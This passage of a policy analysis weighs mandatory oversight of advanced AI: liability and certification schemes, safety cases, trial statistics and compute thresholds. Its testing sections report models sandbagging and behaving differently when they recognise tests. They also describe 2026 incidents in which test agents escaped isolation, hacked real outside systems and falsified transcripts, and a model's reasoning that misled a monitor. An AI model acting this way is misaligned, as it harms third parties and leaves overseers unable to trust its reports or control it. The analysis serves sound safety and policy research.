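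Suppose a power company lets Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, manage part of its grid, and Alder causes a blackout that costs other businesses $2 billion. If Alder has a certificate, those businesses must prove that somebody designed, built or operated it negligently. If they win but every company responsible is bankrupt, they can claim the shortfall from a fund the agency runs.

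If Alder has no certificate, the businesses only have to show that it caused the harm (strict liability). They can also collect the full $2 billion from any company in the chain, including a software firm that merely built Alder into its product. That firm would then have to sue the others for their share. The developer's business customers would therefore have a strong reason to insist on certified models, even if the developer was willing to take the risk.

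Certification needs a passing standard just as approval does, but an agency's mistakes do less damage under certification because a safe model that fails the test can still be sold. Scherer also gives each institution the work it does best. Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case, but they act only after harm and hear from experts the parties have hired. An agency can look at the technology as a whole, although Scherer admits that specialists in today's AI may struggle to judge future AI.

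The scheme is weakest against the disasters that supporters of a mandate fear most, because no company could pay for the damage, however strict its liability. The fund also covers only certified systems, so victims of an uncertified model could receive no compensation.

Recent proposals use a weaker incentive. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told MeriTalk that an optional certificate could help a developer show in a negligence case that it had met the standard of care. A developer without one would face only ordinary negligence claims, so it would have less reason to apply than under Scherer's scheme. Ball has proposed a similar legal shield. *Liability for Misuse of Models* notes that Ball's shield would not protect a developer whose model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. That exception seems right, since a developer has more control over its own tests than over its customers.

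### Whether open development is safer

Some opponents of control think secrecy is itself the danger. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) distrusted any small group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They argued that many people can find the faults in public code, but closed projects escape this outside criticism. They also argued that secrecy doesn't reliably keep AGI from bad people, because a member might defect, an outsider might seize the project by force, or its leaders might be corrupted.

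They also thought a ban would fail. Before a breakthrough that convinced the public, governments would not give up the benefits of ordinary AI, and afterwards the value of AGI would be too obvious to forgo. A ban that only the more responsible countries obeyed could be riskier than none, since it would move the work to countries that cared less about ethics.

Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI project themselves, call their preference for openness an intuition. They recognise that terrorists could copy an open project, but argue that terrorist groups make little use of the plentiful dangerous knowledge that is already public, because people with the skill to apply it rarely join them. That was reasonable in 2012, but a sufficiently capable model could supply the missing skill. The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because outsiders can test a published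 model but can't read its weights as they would read code, and nobody can recall the copies if a serious fault is found.

Opponents of licensing disagree with each other about open weights. Ball argued in July 2026 that models with published weights are "inherently decelerationist", because they discourage companies from investing in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this, and says the conduct that alarmed Washington involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights as such.

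### Which arguments count against any mandate

Most of these objections apply with full force only to approval in advance:

| Argument | Against approval in advance | Against binding safety plans |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who ignore the rules will win | Yes | Yes, but plans cause less delay |
| Procedures outlast the methods behind them | Yes | Weakly, since developers can revise their plans |
| Costs and scarce assessors protect large firms | Yes, because a queue holds up releases | Partly; small firms can be exempt |
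| Whoever grants permission gains power | Yes | Weakly, since nobody has to grant permission |
| Existing law, liability and defences are enough | Yes | Yes |
| Open development is safer | Yes, if permits restrict publication of weights | Hardly, if the plan only requires testing and disclosure |

Only the claims about rivals and existing law, if true, would justify having no mandate at all. A government worried about rivals could still require steps that take very little time, such as publishing a plan or reporting accidents. The claim that existing law is enough leaves less room for compromise, because it implies that even an easy procedure has no purpose.

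### The Trump administration's reasons

President Trump has mainly defended voluntary commitments as a way to keep America ahead in AI. Koonin reports that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 executive order, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership. The order he signed on 2 June invites developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models. It does not require licensing or preclearance, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

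The executive order relies on existing criminal law to address misuse. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing that law against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The administration has also asked Congress for a single national standard, which is an argument against differing state mandates but doesn't rule out a federal one.

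After the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. Vice President Vance raised a different concern the same day, according to amuse on X. He granted that AI carries real risks and said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", but was uneasy that the leading companies were the ones asking for rules. A particular rule could ruin these companies, as Trump feared, or benefit them, as Vance suspected, depending on what it cost and whom it covered, but it could hardly do both.

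Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the June order a notable departure from the administration's "innovation first" approach. On the day Trump signed it, Kristian Stout of ICLE praised the decision to reject mandatory licensing but warned that a voluntary review built on classified benchmarks could still become a gate that favoured established companies (ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)). The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI followed within weeks.

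Competition is the main difficulty with relying on promises. Lawfare reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors moved ahead, and that OpenAI cut its pre-release testing time. September's White House Accord partly addresses this because rivals made the same commitments together. But the first company to break a commitment would still gain whatever time the others spent keeping it.

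## Whether testing can show what the procedures would have to show

A licensing agency, a private auditor and a treaty inspector would all have to judge models mostly from test results, so how well each form of oversight worked would depend on how much a test can prove.

### Five claims about a model

The proposals differ over who judges the evidence. Between them, they would require a developer to establish up to five claims:

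| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | When a procedure needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a given dangerous ability | Tests by people who try to get the best out of it, with its safeguards off | During training, before internal use, and after major updates |
| Its safeguards hold | Attempts by red teams to get around them; records of misuse | Before release, then continuously |
| It pursues the intended aims in new situations and when unobserved | Tests of behaviour, records of past use, inspection of its internal workings | Before internal use |
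| People can stop and correct it | Shutdown drills; trials of whether monitors catch planted misbehaviour | Before it first runs with tools, including in tests |
| Its weights and test environment are secure | Attempted break-ins by outside experts; access records | Before training starts |

A developer doesn't need every claim for every danger. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter much whether its safeguards would stop it from helping. Inability is the simplest claim to argue, and tests suit it well because a tester can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds.

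Developers are becoming less able to make this argument as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An AGI would presumably have many of the dangerous abilities, so its developer would have to rely mostly on the other four claims.

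Security is the most familiar of those four, since companies have long paid outsiders to try to break into their computers. The claim about aims is the hardest to test. A tester can observe what a model does in a few thousand situations, but the claim also covers situations nobody has tried, including ones where the model has no reason to think anyone is watching.

### A safety case for one claim

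Engineers in other dangerous industries set out claims like these in a safety case. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep the document up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests isn't sufficient. An audit that only confirms that a company followed its own plan would therefore not be a safety case.

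Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four categories, starting with total inability to cause a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works out an argument of this type for cyberattacks. On that pattern, the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, might write:

1. Claim: Alder, working without human help, can't cause a blackout by attacking a power company's computers.
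2. Risk model: an attacker would have to enter the company's office network, get from there into the control system, and stay long enough to do damage. Anyone who can't manage one of these stages can't cause the blackout.
3. Proxy task: testers build a copy of such a network with weaker defences than a real one. If Alder can't reach the control system there, it couldn't do so at a real company.
4. Setting: the testers switch off Alder's refusals, give it good tools and allow two days for each attempt.
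5. Result: Alder fails in all 200 attempts.
6. Conclusion: Alder lacks the ability. **(Weakest step)**

Alder may have failed because the testers gave it poor instructions, and an attacker with better ones could succeed. It may also have deliberately performed below its ability. Many copies working together might manage what one copy could not, and the result doesn't show what next year's tools could do. The proxy task may also differ from a real attack, since real networks contain mistakes that nobody would think to reproduce in a test.

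Writing the argument down at least lets a critic see where to attack it. A regulator given only the test result would have to guess the reasoning that connects it to a blackout. But the person who writes a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe, so someone else should look for reasons it might not be.

### How many trials a developer needs

Alder's 200 failures prove less than they seem to. Suppose a model has a probability p of doing something dangerous in any one trial. It gets through a single trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

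(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**.

After 200 attempts without a success, Alder's developer can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below 1.5%. At 1.5%, an attacker could expect about 15 successes in 1,000 attempts. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean trials, the figure used in the discussion of Aguirre's guarantees. If a single trial goes wrong, it needs about 4.7 million. Even one in a million may be too high, because a model that carries out ten million tasks a day would do the dangerous thing about ten times a day.

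Trials of this size take a lot of computing time when each run is long. In the testing incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At 10 hours each, three million runs would take about four months on 10,000 parallel copies.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Three million repetitions of the blackout test would provide a lot of evidence about one imitation network but very little about anything else. Representative trials would have to resemble the situations the model will meet in use, in roughly the right proportions, and nobody knows those proportions before release. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to.

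### Models that recognise tests

A clean test record puts an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises every test and never tampers with its monitoring during one, but does so once in every 1,000 real tasks. Three million trials would then show no tampering, and the developer would report a rate below one in a million when the true rate is a thousand times higher.

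If Alder recognises only a share r of the tests, the rest still count, and the bound becomes 3/(n × (1 − r)). When r is 90%, the developer needs 30 million clean trials instead of three million. The number needed grows without limit as r approaches 100%. Since the developer doesn't know r, it can't calculate the bound from its clean record.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were tests. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and all three companies have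 since released stronger models.

These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because being asked may make them suspicious. The scores could also be too low if a model answered dishonestly, and Li and colleagues did not test whether any did.

Other researchers have looked for signs that models recognize tests without being asked about it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports such signs in a model's internal activity on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Models don't always put their suspicions into words. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, according to its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The share can also change during training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5,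 it rose from 20% to 80%, according to the system card cited by Li and colleagues.

Findings conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test that always aroused suspicion would understate the rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But *SayDo* found no sign of suspicion in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries, and concluded that suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

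Experiments that alter a model's ability to recognise tests are better evidence that this recognition affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that when OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models against covert behaviour, the behaviour decreased but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

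However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models changed their behaviour little when they said they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models.

The conflict is itself a problem for a regulator. If every model behaved 40% better in tests, officials could correct for that, but they can't correct for an effect of unknown size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

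### Dangers that tests missed

Tests can also miss dangers even when a model isn't reacting to being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as before. In other work, people got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In some experiments, models did react to the tests, scoring lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. This would undermine an argument from inability like Alder's.

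Expert assessments also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The month before, a Claude model under test had spent hours breaking into outside systems, though Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had not switched on the safeguards that customers' models have. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got out, and California is now suing the company over the break-in.

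Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems.

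The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They carried on because they expected the scoring to include a further check, but OpenAI's version had none, so the attack did not improve their scores.

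OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' messages, but they decided the test could continue, Axios reports. OpenAI began stopping the runs only on 19 July. Four days later, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But OpenAI could have stopped the test in June. Showing that people can stop a model therefore also requires showing that they will notice the danger and act on it.

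OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-ins.

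Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that tested 500 runs drawn at random from that pool would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the six. The six were also not independent, since four came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company.

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The same problem arose at other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. According to Axios, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems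 during testing.

### What the tests had shown about these models

Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before release and says the audit did not indicate misalignment this severe. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with extra training in respecting boundaries. The version without the extra training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake. A regulator with the same results would probably have approved the model too.

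Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards finishing the task and had acted recklessly. It reversed its main conclusion within six weeks even though it had full records of what the models did and wrote, which is more than an outside assessor would usually have.

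Most safety cases would rest on agent transcripts, which may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them, though always on a small scale.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to see whether newer models would repeat it. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action 82% of the time, Claude Opus 5 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%. These figures may be too high, because the automated system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Recognising the simulation seems to have made these models behave worse, the opposite of the pattern with DeepSeek's model. Although Anthropic knew exactly which failure it was looking for, it couldn't say how often that failure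 would occur in real use.

### Testing as a hazard

All of these models did their damage during testing, so a law requiring more tests by more organisations could make such incidents more common unless it also regulated the tests.

Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use because testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. They have good reason to, since a thief who stole the weights could do the same. But OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Testing also happens before anyone knows what the model can do, so designers of the test environment have to guess how strong it needs to be.

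A mandatory procedure could treat a test of a dangerous ability as a hazardous activity with its own conditions. Before the test began, someone outside the team running it would confirm that the environment was isolated, including any part a contractor built. The instructions would state which systems the model may attack, which Anthropic's instructions did not do. Monitors would run throughout, and a named person would have a duty to stop the test.

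OpenAI has adopted some of this voluntarily. For the most severe alerts, its staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitors also have weaknesses. Anthropic tried one on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

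Safer tests may also be less informative. Cutting a model off from the internet limits the harm it can do, but gives it more clues that it is in a test. Keeping the safeguards on protects outsiders, but then the test measures the product with its safeguards instead of the model's underlying ability. A procedure would have to specify how much realism a developer may give up for safety, and this would probably differ between a test of hacking and a test of chemistry knowledge, where the model only answers questions.

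### What other evidence could add

Supporters of mandatory procedures don't want decisions to depend on tests alone. Tests before release could begin a longer process that also draws on limited release, inspection of models' internal workings and incident reports.

Staged release provides more trials. If a developer let 20,000 customers use Alder and each gave it five tasks a day, the model would complete three million tasks in a month. These would be real tasks, so Alder couldn't behave well merely because it recognised a test. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* could limit the release in this way.

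Staged release works only if somebody notices the failures. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and meanwhile its record looked cleaner than it was. The early customers also have to resemble later ones, and the failures have to be small enough to survive. Staged release therefore provides good evidence about frequent, visible faults, but it can't safely provide evidence about a first failure that nobody could correct. It also comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use.

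Inspecting a model's internal workings might directly address the problem of models recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. If that worked on any model, developers could go back to using the 3/n bound. But these researchers knew the behaviour was there because they had created it. In a real case, the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's inspection gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Bengio and colleagues warn that current techniques depend on major simplifications and can mislead. An outside assessor would also need access to the weights, which developers guard closely.

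Incident reports have already proved useful. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, and found three incidents within two days. Reports can also show that a safety case is wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had together reached milestones that none could have reached separately. This refutes an argument a developer might have made before July, that its agents were harmless because each was too weak to do much alone. Any later safety case has to cover groups of agents.

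A report is more useful if an independent investigator determines the cause. According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluator that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fix would work. This could take weeks or months. The OpenAI investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and had to let the company redact non-public information. A mandate could guarantee more time and access, but it would also have to deal with developers that report falsely. Even complete reporting would cover only failures that had already happened.

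Ryan Greenblatt, one of those investigators, doubted in 2025 that companies would produce high-assurance safety cases in time. Greenblatt used the term for arguments, open to outside audit, that an AI system poses very little risk to humanity's survival. Companies would need security good enough to keep the most capable states from stealing the weights, which Greenblatt thought no company was likely to reach within four years. They would also need to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. Greenblatt saw less than a 20% chance that companies would make such cases before deploying AI that outperforms top human experts.

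The 2026 incidents support the doubt about security, since OpenAI couldn't keep its own test agents away from its stored secrets, and state attackers might be more capable. The incidents are weaker evidence about scheming. Anthropic's models did not try to conceal what they had done, and though many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to hide cheating, they were pursuing a test score and not a long-term plan. A regulator could also accept a lower standard for a model well short of AGI, which might still be shown safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

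Greenblatt also thought companies were unlikely to pause without outside pressure. A mandate would supply that pressure, so the forecast is partly an argument for one. But a law can't guarantee that the missing methods will be developed by a given date, so requiring high assurance, as Aguirre's licences would, could amount to a ban.

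## Which projects the rules would cover

A law on AGI has to specify which projects it covers, and the term "AGI" is too vague for that. Goertzel and Pitt believed there was a real difference between narrow AI and AGI but said they would find it hard to turn that difference into a rigorous test. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A dozen AGI specialists had recently held a workshop largely to devise such tests, but they recommended a looser kind of evaluation instead.

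Lawmakers choose something they can measure and hope it indicates how dangerous a project is. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the size of the company, and what the model can do in tests.

| Substitute | Who measures it, and when | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, from its plans, before training | Makers of ordinary models, once large runs become common | Efficient models; abilities added after the main run |
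| Revenue or research spending | Accountants, every year | Large companies whose AI work is harmless | Small teams; under a revenue test, also rich laboratories with nothing to sell |
| Tested capability | Testers with access, once at least part of the training is done | Makers of models that do well in tests but not in practice | Models nobody tests; abilities the tests overlook |

### What a compute threshold catches

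The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act use 10^26. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the main reasons for choosing compute. Among models of the same type, more training compute usually means more capability. Officials can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily. A high threshold also exempts small developers, because only large companies can pay for the biggest training runs.

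No research shows that danger begins at 10^26, however. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that used this number, saw it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Any fixed number also goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the compute needed for that ability falls to a third each year, the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty. After three years, a developer would need only

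10^26 / 3^3 = 10^26 / 27 ≈ **3.7 × 10^24 FLOP**

This is below the European threshold as well as the American one.

Efficiency may be improving faster than that. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold improvement. Over roughly two years, that is about 5.7-fold a year, and the same sum gives

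10^26 / 5.7^3 ≈ 10^26 / 185 ≈ **5.4 × 10^23 FLOP**

On MIRI's figures for H100 chips (about $500,000 for 16, which do 10^22 operations in a week), the hardware for a month-long run would be:

| | Training compute | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 37,000 | $1.2 billion |
| In three years, at 3× a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,400 | $43 million |
| In three years, at 5.7× a year | 5.4 × 10^23 | 200 | $6 million |

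The speedrun is a recent and well-documented measurement, but its model is tiny, and some of the improvement may come from making the chips work faster, which saves time without saving operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help only in large training runs and do little, or even harm, in small ones. The speedrun would miss those methods, and some of the tricks that win it may not work on a frontier model, so the true rate for frontier models could be higher or lower than 5.7.

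OpenAI provided some evidence from the frontier in November, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the main training run, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen (the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token, or piece of text). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls each year by about twice the difference between GPT-3.5 (0.99) and GPT-4 (0.91).

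Larger runs also lower the loss, so this doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two. The faster trend also covers less than a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Still, a legislator setting a threshold shouldn't assume that efficiency will improve no more than threefold a year.

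A threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 23 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models, with a 5% chance of more than 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median forecast is 81, with a 5% chance of more than 148. Most of these models would be well behind the frontier by then.

The two errors need opposite corrections. A government worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, has to lower the threshold every year to keep catching models with that ability, but one that wants to watch the newest and least understood models has to raise it to keep covering the same number of models. The European Commission can amend its figure by delegated act, without new legislation, and California's SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data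 Innovation. Either process could keep the number current, but officials would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

The compute threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's US bill would have let Anthropic, a leading developer, release most of its 2026 models without government testing. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

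### Why compute now captures less

Compute thresholds date from a time when developers used about 99% of a model's training compute in pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the share used in later training at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. A law can count those extra operations, but they may add much more ability than one would expect from their number. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts.

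This kind of training produced the reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. These models also do better on many tasks when they use more computation per question, so a customer could make an approved model more capable by paying for that computation, without any further training. A law could try to count this as extra training compute, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the conversion rate between the two could differ from task to task.

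Large teams of agents create a similar gap. A team can achieve more than any one agent, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but a model's training compute is the same whether one copy is running or 1,200. Aguirre's proposal does cap computation during use, at 10^20 operations per second. At the speed assumed above, reaching that cap would take about 100,000 H100 chips, so it would affect only enormous systems. Officials would also have to decide whether 1,200 cooperating agents count as one system.

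Even the training operations are hard to count. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, plans a run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the American threshold. It uses another 0.15 × 10^26 to have an older model write practice problems, and 0.1 × 10^26 to repeat work after a crash. Alder's total could be from 0.9 to 1.15 × 10^26, depending on which operations count under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether each of these extra uses should count, and point out that states might answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in the next. They also ask what happens if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the design's origin means the new model is covered too.

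### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds are crude. *Defending Compute Thresholds* argues that laws use them because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance for extra attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also discusses compute as an initial filter. On this view, a project that crosses the threshold should be examined more closely, and the findings should decide which duties apply.

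Using a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. If passing 10^25 FLOP only obliged a developer to notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests, the maker of a harmless model would lose a few weeks at most. The filter doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody would look at them more closely. It also has to be set low to be useful, so it will catch many harmless models.

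One possible improvement is to use effective compute, which adjusts the count of operations for better methods. If this year's methods get three times as much from each operation as those in use when the law passed, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold. But officials would need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and companies keep their methods secret, including any that could make a small run dangerous.

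### Measuring the model instead

A threshold based on pretraining loss would automatically account for better methods, since they lower the loss just as more compute does. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Legislators could also use pretraining loss to decide which models a law covers, and developers could measure it during training.

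Unfortunately, loss misses reinforcement learning altogether, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. IT之家 gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that applied to every model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal.

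Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because they test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible when companies cooperate. According to thezvi, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. A regulator would need a secret test text that no developer had trained on.

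The most direct option is to define the covered models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, write and update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. The EU already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. That keeps the law focused on the frontier, but once newer models overtook a model, it could drop out of the definition without becoming any safer.

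A bigger problem is that nobody can test a model before training it, so regulators can't use a capability threshold to decide which projects need permission to start, or which must protect their weights from the first day. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulation is partly meant to find out which abilities are dangerous, but lawmakers would need to know this already to write a law that applies only after clear signs of danger. A capability threshold would also have the weaknesses of the tests it relies on, and a company could test half-heartedly to avoid the rules.

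### Regulating companies instead of models

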